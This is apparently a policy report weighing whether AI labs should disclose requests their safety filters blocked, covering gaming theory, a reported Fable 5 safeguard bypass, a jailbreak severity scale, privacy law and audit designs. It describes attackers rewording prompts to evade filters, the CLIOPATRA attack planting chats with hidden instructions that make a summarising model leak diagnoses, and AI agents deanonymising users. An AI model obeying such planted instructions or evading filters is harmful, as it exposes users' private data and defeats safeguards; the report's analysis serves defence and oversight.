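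Anthropic says on its help page that it charges for some blocked requests "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", which suggests that repeated attempts are useful to attackers. The charge mainly deters people who send thousands of requests, since it is small for a single question. A free sample would weaken that deterrent slightly by showing attackers some of what the filters block without their having to pay for it.

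### How people respond to a hidden rule

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning theory about rules that people try to get around. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who can change his details at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so he makes a change if it gets him accepted and costs less than 2. In one example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do better and starts to favour them in admissions. Parents respond by filling their attics with unread books.

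The Jury can prepare for this by making the rule stricter than it would otherwise need to be. Anthropic's safety margin works similarly.

Hardt and colleagues wrote that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions, though they accepted that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well. They also tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where changing a message can make it less useful to the sender. For example, a spammer who removes the link to malware gets past the filter, but the message no longer serves its purpose. Attackers who use a chatbot have a similar problem, because disguising a request is only worthwhile if the answer is still useful.

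Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when the Jury keeps its rule secret and people try to learn it from labelled samples, such as their friends' loan applications and the bank's decisions. A published set of blocked requests would be a sample of this kind, though it would show only the rejections. They define the price of opacity as

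price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

Here *f* is the real rule and *f̂* is what people believe it to be. The first term is the share of people the bank misjudges when they adapt to their guess, and the second is the share it misjudges when they know the rule. If the difference is positive, secrecy causes more mistakes than it prevents.

For example, suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone with a true credit score of at least 50, and anyone can raise their apparent score by up to 10 points without becoming more reliable. The bank sets the pass mark at 60. If it publishes the mark, everyone with a true score from 50 to 59 raises their apparent score to 60 and gets a loan, while nobody below 50 can reach it, so the bank lends to exactly the people it wants to.

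Now suppose the mark is secret, and applicants guess from their friends' results that it is 59, one point too low. Those with scores from 50 to 58 move up to 59, those already at 59 do nothing, and the bank rejects them all. If these people are 10% of applicants, the error rate rises from zero to 10%. If they guess 61 instead, only the applicants at 50 give up, because they can't reach 61. If scores are evenly spread between 50 and 59, the error rate then rises to only 1%.

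Ghalme and colleagues also simulated these responses with 20,222 records from the lending website Prosper. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and still by about 4 when they had 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have passed under a published rule were turned down. People with few social connections did worst because they had fewer results to learn from.

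Published examples would probably be more useful to a nurse with no technical colleagues to ask than to a professional attacker who has already tested the safety filter. Anthropic tells blocked users that they can edit their message and try again, so honest people are already adapting to a rule they can't see.

Labs also change their filters often, so users may be adapting to an old version. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modelled people who respond to a weighted average of past rules. In the worst cases, hiding the current rule multiplied the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly people forget old rules. A *γ* of 0.9 means ten times as many mistakes. In other cases, the multiplier was the largest number of starting points that people could disguise as the same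 thing.

However, Shao and colleagues assume that some rule would still sort everyone correctly after people had adapted to it. There is probably no such rule for dual-use requests, because a security tester and a criminal can send identical text. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) also identifies a broad set of conditions in which a firm gains by publishing its algorithm. That is a good reason to doubt blanket claims that secrecy works, but a lab would still need to find out whether its own filter meets those conditions.

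### When one miss could be catastrophic

The price of opacity gives every mistake equal weight, which is reasonable for decisions about small loans but not for a filter meant to prevent an epidemic.

In Ghalme and colleagues' model, secrecy only changes decisions in one direction. Everyone whose result differs would pass under a published rule and fails under a secret one. Some of them deserved to pass and some didn't. For a safety filter, this means that

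price of opacity = *W* − *H*

where *W* is the share of requests that are harmless and blocked only because the rule is secret, and *H* is the share that are harmful and stopped only because it is secret. If a miss does *k* times as much damage as a wrong block, secrecy is the better policy when *k* × *H* is greater than *W*.

Suppose that keeping a filter's rule secret makes it wrongly block 10,000 more requests out of 10 million and stop one more harmful request. Publishing the rule would lead to 9,999 fewer mistakes overall, but secrecy would still be better if missing the harmful request were more than 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block. Real help with a biological weapon could easily be that much worse than a blocked homework question, but one swear word isn't.

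Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, proved a related result for pass marks on a test. Keeping a given mark secret never lets through more unqualified people than publishing it, but the fewest qualified people are rejected when it is published. In one of their examples, scores range from 0 to 2, only people with at least 1.9 are qualified, and the pass mark is 2. Applicants will raise their score by up to one point if they expect to pass by doing so. If they know the mark, 47% of the unqualified applicants pass. If they all think it is probably 1.8, the unqualified applicants all fail because none of them aims as high as 2.

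This example makes secrecy look better than it would be for a chatbot, because each applicant gets only one try. A chatbot user who aims too low sees a block notice and can correct the mistake by trying again. In a test with a simple decision tree, *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) found that the benefit of hiding a fixed rule disappeared within 100 observed decisions. A language filter would take longer to learn because it is far more complicated. The paper also found that drawing a rule at random from several leaves people uncertain even after disclosure, though this suits one-off decisions better than a filter that people can query many times.

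A wide safety margin could make publication safe even when a miss would be terrible. In another of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the pass mark is above the true standard by the most that anyone can raise their score. Publishing the mark then lets no unqualified people through, as in the bank example. *H* is zero in both examples, so the size of *k* doesn't matter.

Nobody knows how far a skilled attacker can disguise a request, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. A wide margin between what a filter blocks and what is really harmful also causes the over-refusal that critics hope published samples would reduce. If critics persuaded a lab to narrow that margin, later samples would be more useful to attackers, because the filter's line would be closer to harmful requests.

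Labs have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Cohen and colleagues show that releasing part of a rule can work better than releasing all or none of it, if the partial release helps qualified people more than unqualified ones. For example, a technology company might tell job candidates which topics to study without giving them the questions. A lab does something similar when it publishes a list of categories.

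### When gaming justifies secrecy

Companies and governments often defend secret algorithms by saying that people would otherwise "game the system". Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that they exaggerate this danger. They studied decisions such as loans, hiring and parole, and concluded that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if it meets all of these conditions:

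1. The decision relies on a proxy that is only loosely connected to what the decision-maker wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. The change is worth its cost.
4. The change improves the result without making the person more deserving.

Knowing how credit decisions are made often doesn't help people game them. Someone who learns that late payments lower their score and starts paying on time has become a better borrower, and knowing that income counts doesn't give anyone a higher income.

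AI safety filters meet the conditions much more easily than credit scores do. A filter judges text because it can't detect the user's intent, and the user chooses every word of a typed prompt. Rewording a prompt is cheap, even though users are charged for some blocked requests. Disguising a request for malware also doesn't make it harmless. Cofone and Strandburg's general case for disclosure is therefore weaker for these filters than for credit scores.

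But the conditions apply to each disclosure separately. An attacker who reads a blocked question about natural selection in giraffes learns almost nothing about how to get a harmful answer. A doctor who rewords a harmless question to get past a filter is correcting the filter's mistake, and Cofone and Strandburg count this kind of correction as a benefit.

Cofone and Strandburg also recommend publishing part of a system when publishing all of it would be risky. Banks and credit bureaus, for example, disclose which factors they consider but not the exact weights. This is harder with deep-learning systems that process raw text, which have no short list of factors to publish. For these systems, they suggest disclosing the training data or where it came from. A lab could disclose the invented examples in its training data without revealing any user's request, although the examples would still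 give some idea of what the filter blocks and what it allows.

They also suggest using a better proxy. Proof that someone works for a hospital's security team is much harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt. If a lab relied more on identity and less on wording, attackers would gain less from knowing which wordings the filter blocks.

Cofone and Strandburg warn that decision-makers may use the risk that people will game a system as an excuse to avoid accountability or to hide that the system relies on a poor proxy. A lab that blocks rival AI developers has an obvious motive to do this. Labs also have honest reasons for secrecy, so outsiders shouldn't dismiss concerns about gaming just because they are convenient for the lab. But a lab that refuses to publish harmless requests that its filters blocked should be able to explain what an attacker would learn from them.

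### Kerckhoffs's principle and software flaws

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the system. Security researchers have since applied this principle widely and distrust "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works.

Knowing how a good cipher works doesn't help anyone read the messages, because a secret key protects them, and users can replace the key if someone steals it. A safety filter has nothing comparable. The line between what it blocks and what it allows comes from months of work on rules, examples and thresholds. Every version makes some mistakes, which an attacker can find more easily by knowing how the filter works.

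The principle also allows a lab to keep some things secret. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which applies these ideas to AI, treats obscurity as most dangerous when it is the main protection. A lab could keep its thresholds secret as one protection among several, as long as it had planned for a leak.

Experiments with image classifiers suggest that even a small disclosure can help attackers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) studied attacks that alter a picture so that a classifier mislabels it. The attacks worked better when the attacker knew whether the classifier had a defence, even without any details of that defence. Whether Fable 5 has a defence is already public, and the experiments didn't measure what attackers would gain from a list of blocked text prompts.

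The best argument for openness is that honest researchers find flaws before criminals do. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) makes this argument formally. In its simplest model, two hackers choose between an open system and a closed one that is identical but harder to examine. Honest hackers report flaws so they can be fixed, while criminals exploit or sell them and usually earn much more. The closed system therefore attracts mainly hackers who expect a large reward, so the first person to find a flaw there is more likely to be a criminal.

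Park and Park proved that the result also holds with many systems if there are enough hackers. If an average of five hackers choose a system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1%. But the proof assumes that at least some honest hackers can examine an open system with no effort or expense, and that their reports lead to repairs.

Experience with ordinary software supports them. According to a 2004 account that they quote, software companies used to deny that bugs existed and didn't bother to fix them until researchers began routinely publishing them. Anthropic accepts that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm, and points out that the US government has long agreed. Responsible disclosure usually means giving the maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it.

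When a program's source code is published, researchers can find the flaws that criminals would exploit. Publishing a sample of blocked requests would do much less to close gaps, because researchers would mostly find requests that should not have been blocked.

A programmer can usually fix a software flaw without removing anything that customers need, but when a lab retrains a filter to stop a jailbreak, the filter often blocks a larger number of harmless requests.

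### What one reported bypass cost Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later the US government applied export controls to both models because of the bypass Amazon researchers had found. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

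Some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back before the controls ended, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

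By Anthropic's account, the bypass had given attackers nothing new. Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but every other model Anthropic tested could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong, but users still ended up with a stricter filter.

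These accounts don't describe a public release of the technique, so the case is weak evidence of what attackers would do with published samples. But it shows why a lab might fear even minor outside findings. If someone used a published sample to find a similar weakness, the lab could lose weeks of sales and respond by blocking more, so a policy meant to reduce over-refusal could increase it in the short term. This is only one case, though, and a government won't necessarily react so strongly again.

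Anthropic blamed part of the uncertainty on the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It has drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets points for four things:

- **capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
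- **breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- **ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- **discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential. Publishing a working jailbreak can therefore raise its severity even though the weakness in the model hasn't changed. Anthropic may raise the final level if the points seem too low for the danger, but it may not lower it. Under this scale, a lab would have a strong reason to check, before publishing a sample, that it contains no technique that still works in a slightly different form.

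Capability gain can outweigh all of this. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated only informational, however many people know about it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to discover Log4Shell before any other tool could, but it would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

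By the same test, most harmless blocked requests would be safe to publish one at a time, since their answers are in textbooks or available from other models. But the scale rates complete techniques, so it doesn't measure how much a thousand harmless requests together might help someone find a new technique.

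## Personal and confidential data in blocked requests

Publishing blocked requests could hurt the people who wrote them, because readers can sometimes identify the writer even after the lab removes every name. Counts and broad descriptions are much safer than exact wording, but auditors often need the exact wording to see why a filter blocked a request.

### What people put in their prompts

Safety filters cover subjects that people tend to keep private. A biology filter may block questions about symptoms and test results, and a cybersecurity filter may block code that a company hasn't released. Filters for other harms react to messages about suicide, sex or crime. The record of a blocked request can also include attached files and stored memory, so it may expose far more than the message the person typed.

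The block itself can damage someone's reputation. If colleagues recognised a nurse's request among published samples labelled "bio", they might suspect her of something sinister, even if the filter had blocked it by mistake.

The best measurements of personal data in prompts come from WildChat, the collection of conversations from a free version of ChatGPT. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) ran a commercial detector on a sample of WildChat's English conversations. The detector flagged personal data in over 70% of the queries, even though the dataset's creators had already removed what their own software found. That figure is too high, because some of the names belonged to fictional characters and the detector sometimes mistook code for web addresses. But the researchers also found a real passport number and many access keys for online services.

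Almost 15% of queries mentioned sensitive topics, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that personal-data detectors usually miss. Personal data also appeared where users may not have thought about it, including in 48% of translation requests.

These rates may not apply to blocked requests. WildChat contains a lot of erotic fiction, while the requests that Fable 5 blocks probably contain fewer invented characters and more medical details and company code.

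### The AOL search logs

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by more than 650,000 users, for researchers to study. It had replaced each user's name with a number. Within days, the New York Times identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, homes sold in a local subdivision and several people named Arnold, according to the article quoted in Battelle Media's *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (2006).

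AOL took the file down after about three days, but people had already copied it, and copies stayed online for years. AOL's chief technology officer resigned, and users sued.

Arnold often looked up her friends' illnesses, so a stranger reading her searches could have wrongly concluded that she had them herself. Other searches were more intimate. *The NY Times puts a face on one of AOL's victims* (2006) quotes one user who typed "fear that spouse contemplating cheating".

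AOL's file linked up to three months of each person's searches. A random sample of blocked requests would usually include only one request per person, which gives fewer clues to who that person is. A lab could also leave out account numbers, but auditors then couldn't see the account history that explains why a filter treated two users differently. Even so, one long prompt with attachments can reveal as much about a person as dozens of searches.

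AI has also made it much easier to identify people. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent with web access 40 of the AOL search histories, none of which openly named the searcher. The researchers could confirm 10 of the agent's identifications from public evidence. They had chosen histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so the success rate for all AOL users would be lower.

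Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, matched 43 of 1,250 single conversations (3.4%) to real people. The conversations were anonymised interviews, published by Anthropic, about how people use AI in their work. At the same rate, a sample of 1,000 blocked requests would expose about 34 people. Most prompts are shorter than an interview, so the real number might be lower, but the tools will keep improving after a lab publishes its sample. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, also identified some of the interviewees and concluded that obscurity no longer protects people who write under pseudonyms.

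Users of less common languages face an extra risk of being identified. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), a benchmark based on real chat logs, notes that language alone can identify the few users who don't write in English. Publishing separate samples for each language would help auditors check for bias, but it would be most dangerous for the smallest language groups.

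### What the law and contracts allow

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidance on the difference, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* summarises its three tests:

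- **no record isolation:** no combination of details in the data is unique to one person;
- **no linkage:** nobody can match the data to other data about the same person;
- **no inference:** nobody can draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about the person.

LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) points out that more detailed records are more likely to be unique. A long prompt about someone's illness or job would therefore have trouble passing even the first test for anonymisation. The EDPB guidance is only a draft, and the EU has been discussing changes to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

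If a sample isn't anonymous, the lab needs a legal basis for publishing it. The lab also has to respect the purpose for which it collected the data, although the law gives scientific research some leeway. Information about health, sex life, religion and politics has extra protection, so a lab would usually need the user's explicit consent to publish it. Users can withdraw their consent, but the lab can't recall copies already downloaded.

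Anthropic tells consumers that it may anonymise their data for research. It anonymises business customers' data for research only if their contract permits it. Even with names removed, a business's unreleased code or merger plans would still be confidential.

Sexual images of children can never go into a public sample. Possessing or distributing them is a crime in most countries, so a lab can't give them to ordinary auditors either. It could publish the number of blocked images and the share that matched known abuse material, but those figures wouldn't show how often the filter blocks innocent photographs, such as a parent's picture of a child's rash. Those photographs are also too private to publish. Only people legally allowed to view abuse images could check these blocks.

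### What Anthropic keeps, and for how long

Since Fable 5, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days, including those from businesses that previously had nothing stored. It does this mainly to detect misuse, but said the data would also help it "identify and reduce false positives". It also said it wouldn't use the data for training or anything unrelated to safety. Anthropic says it logs each time a staff member reads a conversation, and that staff can't alter the log.

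For a month, Anthropic holds much of the text needed to audit over-refusal. An auditor who wanted a complete sample would have to draw it within that month, because Anthropic keeps flagged conversations longer but may delete the rest. Customers who accepted storage for safety work would probably not accept publication.

Many objected even to having their data stored. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the rule prompted companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets businesses keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Automated alerts about misuse go to the customer's staff, who can dismiss the mistaken ones. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successors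 without any data storage. Storage for at least 30 days remains the default, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. In August, OpenAI was testing a system that would send it a narrow safety signal without the prompts, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

These arrangements protect customers but make an outside audit harder, because a sample from Anthropic's own storage would leave out those customers' wrongly blocked requests. Banks and hospitals could review their own blocked requests and report how many were harmless, though outsiders couldn't check the figures.

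### One blocked request, disclosed in six ways

Suppose a biology filter blocked this invented prompt:

> I'm Marta Lindqvist, quality manager at the Vessby dairy. Two of our drivers, Jonas and Per, have Q fever. Can *Coxiella burnetii* survive in our milk powder, and what temperature kills it?

The blocked request is an ordinary food-safety question. The filter may have blocked it because *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, is also a potential biological weapon. A lab could disclose the block in several ways.

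| Method | What an auditor would see | What the auditor could still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names | the same prompt without the names of the people and the town | whether the block was a mistake, and which words may have caused it |
| Paraphrase | "A food-safety worker asks whether a bacterium that infected colleagues could survive in a product." | whether the block was probably a mistake, but not which words caused it |
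| Synthetic prompt | "I make cheese, and a farmer who supplies us has brucellosis. Is our cheese safe?" | whether the filter blocks similar requests |
| Clustering | "Food-safety questions about bacteria: 1,240 blocks" | how common such blocks are, if the description is right |
| Differential privacy | "Food-safety questions about bacteria: about 1,243 blocks" | the same, slightly less exactly |
| Consent | the original prompt, if Lindqvist agrees | nearly everything about this block, but nothing about users who said no |

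### Removing names

Removing names preserves most of the wording, but Lindqvist's neighbours might still recognise her if the local paper had reported on the sick drivers. Wen and Li tested this method on a sample of artificial interviews that AI systems had linked to real people. After they masked the names, at least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Replacing details with plausible false ones worked better and halved the systems' average accuracy, but it could mislead an auditor. For example, Lindqvist's question might look less innocent if the lab changed her job.

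Personal data in a request may sometimes trigger the filter. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Anthropic's system for summarising usage, reports that the company's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for résumé advice, possibly because résumés contain so much personal information. If the lab removed that information, an auditor would see a harmless request and no reason for the flag. If a filter reacted to Muslim names, removing the names would hide the bias. A lab could reduce this problem by replacing each name with another from the same group.

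### Paraphrases and synthetic prompts

A good paraphrase hides the writer's identity better, but it can remove the wording that triggered the filter. The paraphrase of Lindqvist's prompt leaves out both Q fever and *Coxiella burnetii*, so the filter might let it through. A paraphrase would lose even more in the case of the fault that made Fable 5.1 refuse lists of digits separated by spaces, because it would show only that the user had sent some digits.

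A lab could run each paraphrase through the same version of the filter and publish only those it still blocks. But this would leave out many of the blocks caused by odd wording, which are often the most useful for finding faults. If 300 of 1,000 paraphrases got through, the lab should at least publish that number, because it suggests how often the exact wording mattered.

Wording can also make a request sound better or worse than it was. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the company's AI-written descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. An AI system might summarise Lindqvist's question as "user asks how a pathogen survives in food", which sounds like a plan to poison people.

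A synthetic prompt is a new prompt modelled on a real one. Tamkin and colleagues used one to explain why Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged conversations about the game Dungeons & Dragons. They printed an invented character sheet full of weapons and damage figures, so readers could see the likely cause without reading anyone's conversation. Outsiders can also send synthetic prompts to a model to check whether the filter blocks them. But outsiders can't use these prompts to estimate how often real users have the same problem, and they have to trust that the lab modelled the prompts on typical blocked requests.

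### Clusters of similar requests

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, groups conversations so that nobody has to read them individually. One AI model summarises each conversation without private details, and software groups similar summaries into clusters. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Another model describes the remaining clusters, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information.

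Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's classifiers. A separate model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the researchers compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. Clusters with many flags but low ratings probably contained false positives, such as programming questions related to security. The method also found probable misses, such as translations of sexually explicit text, because it covered conversations that the classifiers had not flagged. These findings depend on the separate model's ratings being right.

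For this safety work, Anthropic switched off the minimum cluster sizes and let only a few authorised staff see the results. A public version would need the minimums, so it would leave out rare faults. For example, if the minimum were 50 accounts, a fault that affected only 30 would not be included.

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and research groups at Stanford and Oxford design their own studies with the tool. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study, including those that described how users got around its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that wrong categories are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Specialists at Imperial College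 London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed.

However, an attacker who can add chats to the data may be able to extract someone's secrets. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this in *CLIOPATRA* on their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical chats. The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis. He writes chats with the same details so that Clio groups them with the target's chat, and hides instructions in them that tell the summarising model to reveal private information. If the minimum cluster size is 50, he sends 49 copies, so Clio keeps the cluster only if the target's chat joins it. The attack revealed the diagnosis in up to 65% of cases.

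Anthropic considers such attacks impractical because the attacker doesn't know which dates a study will cover, and the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge amount of traffic. Random sampling would give less protection if the sample came only from blocked requests. In the hypothetical day of traffic described earlier, the filter blocked about 41,000 of 10 million requests, so planted requests that were blocked would make up a share of blocked requests about 240 times as large as their share of all traffic. This is another reason to choose an audit's dates at random after they have passed.

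### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. It requires that, for every possible result,

P(result with her data) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(result without her data)

and that the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller *ε* means stronger protection. With *ε* = 0.5, including Lindqvist's request could make any result at most 1.65 times as likely.

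A lab can meet this standard for a count by adding random noise. If each person counts at most once and *ε* is 0.5, the noise will be between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time. That would leave a count of 1,240 useful but make a count of 3 almost meaningless. Counting each person once would also understate the burden on a biologist who triggers the filter in every session. Privacy loss adds up across counts, so if the lab published twelve monthly counts that could each include the same person, the total *ε* would be 6, and the limit would rise from 1.65 to about 400.

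Auditors could use these counts to compare languages or see whether blocks fell after an update, but they couldn't read any prompts. A lab can't publish Lindqvist's prompt under differential privacy, because that result would be practically impossible without her data. Tamkin and colleagues say differential privacy is also hard to apply to written descriptions like Clio's, although Annamalai and colleagues mention a system, Urania, that offers formal differential privacy guarantees.

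### Asking the blocked user

A lab could ask for consent in the notice that tells users about a block, and show them exactly what it would publish. If a user agreed, auditors would get the original wording. But Lindqvist can't consent for her two drivers, whose illness she mentioned, and she has no right to release her employer's secrets.

The sample would also be skewed, because people with something to hide or lose are less likely to agree. In the hypothetical sample of 1,000 blocks, 23 requests were harmful and 977 harmless. If 10% of the harmless users and 1% of the harmful ones agreed, the published sample would contain about 98 harmless requests and probably no harmful ones. On average, the filter's precision would appear to be about 0.2% instead of 2.3%.

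Consent also changes the mix of harmless requests, since a patient has more reason to withhold a diagnosis than a student has to withhold a homework question. Mireshghallah and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared WildChat with ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had chosen one by one to share. ShareGPT had much higher proportions of explanations, factual questions and code, probably because of that choice.

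If the lab reported the share of users in each category who agreed to publication, auditors could partly correct for the skew in the sample. For example, if half of the students but only 5% of the patients agreed, auditors could count each student's request as 2 and each patient's as 20. This would work only if the patients who agreed had asked the same kinds of questions as those who refused. Patients with the most embarrassing questions would probably refuse most often, so a filter that blocked those questions too readily would still look better than it was.

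## Ways to let outsiders check blocked requests

An outside auditor could read a random sample of blocked requests in private and publish only the rates. This would answer many questions about over-refusal without exposing users or helping attackers much, but the public would have to trust the auditor. No major lab appears to have arranged such an audit. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators more access in autumn 2026, but mainly to study how AI models behave during training and inside the company.

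### Six possible designs

| Design | Who sees what | What it can detect | Main risk | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public samples from low-risk categories | anyone sees real blocked requests | over-refusal in those categories | exposing users | the lab |
| Delayed release | anyone sees requests that an old filter blocked and the new one allows | past over-refusal, and whether an update helped | exposing users | the lab |
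| Users sharing their own blocks | users see their blocks and the reasons, and an archive sees what they donate | odd faults, and rates if the volunteers form a panel | exposing people whom the users mention | the lab, by withholding reasons |
| Secure room | vetted researchers read full records | over-refusal, bias and some misses | leaks | the lab, or whoever vets the researchers |
| Auditor who publishes only rates | the auditor reads full records, and the public sees numbers | precision and the false positive rate | a careless or captured auditor | the lab, if it hires the auditor |
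| Test service | outsiders see the filter's verdict on their own prompts | over-refusal, bias and gaps on the subjects they choose | attackers searching for weak spots | the lab |

Public samples would suit a filter for a low-risk subject such as profanity, but the complaints about Fable 5 concern biology and cybersecurity, which a lab can't treat as low-risk. A lab could publish only the harmless requests that its biology filter blocked, but readers would also need to know how many blocked requests it had left out.

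Delayed release avoids part of this problem. Before replacing a filter, the lab saves a random sample of the requests it blocked. The lab then runs them through the new filter and publishes only the ones the new filter allows. An attacker could learn little more from these than from sending the same requests to the model.

Anthropic could have published a sample of blocked requests in August, when its new biology filter cut fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Of 1,000 random requests that the old filter had blocked, roughly 850 would probably have passed the new one. Anthropic could have published those with personal data removed and given only a count of the rest. Many of the rest would probably have concerned virology, toxicology and molecular design, topics that Anthropic said Fable 5 would still send to a weaker model. But if labs had to publish only after replacing a filter, a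 lab could avoid publishing anything by repeatedly adjusting its existing one, so a fixed deadline would work better.

Users can already see most of their own blocks, and Anthropic lets customers export their data. If the exported files included block notices, an independent archive could collect them from volunteers. To avoid mostly absurd examples, the archive could recruit a panel in advance, as television ratings companies do, and count all its members' requests. If 1,000 people each sent 20 requests a day for 30 days and the filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, the panel would record about 2,400 wrong blocks among 600,000 requests. The lab couldn't easily prevent such a panel. But the panel would be skewed, like any sample based on consent, and it couldn't measure how many harmful requests get through, because attackers wouldn't join.

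Approved researchers would read complete records on the lab's computers in a secure room and take out only notes that someone had checked. They could see the attached files and account histories that explain many apparent cases of bias. METR, a non-profit evaluator, already takes similar precautions with labs' secrets. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR checks the backgrounds of the people it hires, rehearses awkward questions with them, and lets only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model see its output. A leak of blocked requests would be worse than a leak of most company secrets, because it would also expose customers.

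If the lab decides which researchers to approve, it might turn away its critics, while a regulator might be as slow as those handling requests for platform data under EU law.

An auditor who publishes only the filter's error rates would need the same records but could work with a smaller team, which would make a leak less likely. However, the public couldn't see any of the filter's mistakes.

A test service would let outsiders submit test prompts instead of reviewing real requests. For each prompt, the lab would return the filter's verdict, the category and the filter version, without passing the prompt to the main model. Testers could then tell the filter's blocks from the model's refusals, which most of the outside studies of Fable 5 couldn't do. If a filter blocked 1% of harmless questions in English and 2% in Swahili, testers would need about 2,300 questions in each language to have an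 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Attackers could use the service to look for wordings that get through, so the lab would have to register users and limit their prompts. A dishonest lab could also give testers a more lenient filter than its customers get, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to pollute less during official tests. Testers could check for this by sending some of the same prompts from ordinary accounts.

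### What outside evaluators can see now

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

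Reviewing blocked requests doesn't seem to be part of METR's job. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that embedded evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training. That role clearly covers a filter that misses a request for a biological weapon, but probably not one that blocks biology homework.

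The consultancy Accenture will test model safeguards as part of its work for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This doesn't necessarily give Accenture access to blocked requests, because testers can attack a safeguard without reading anything customers have sent.

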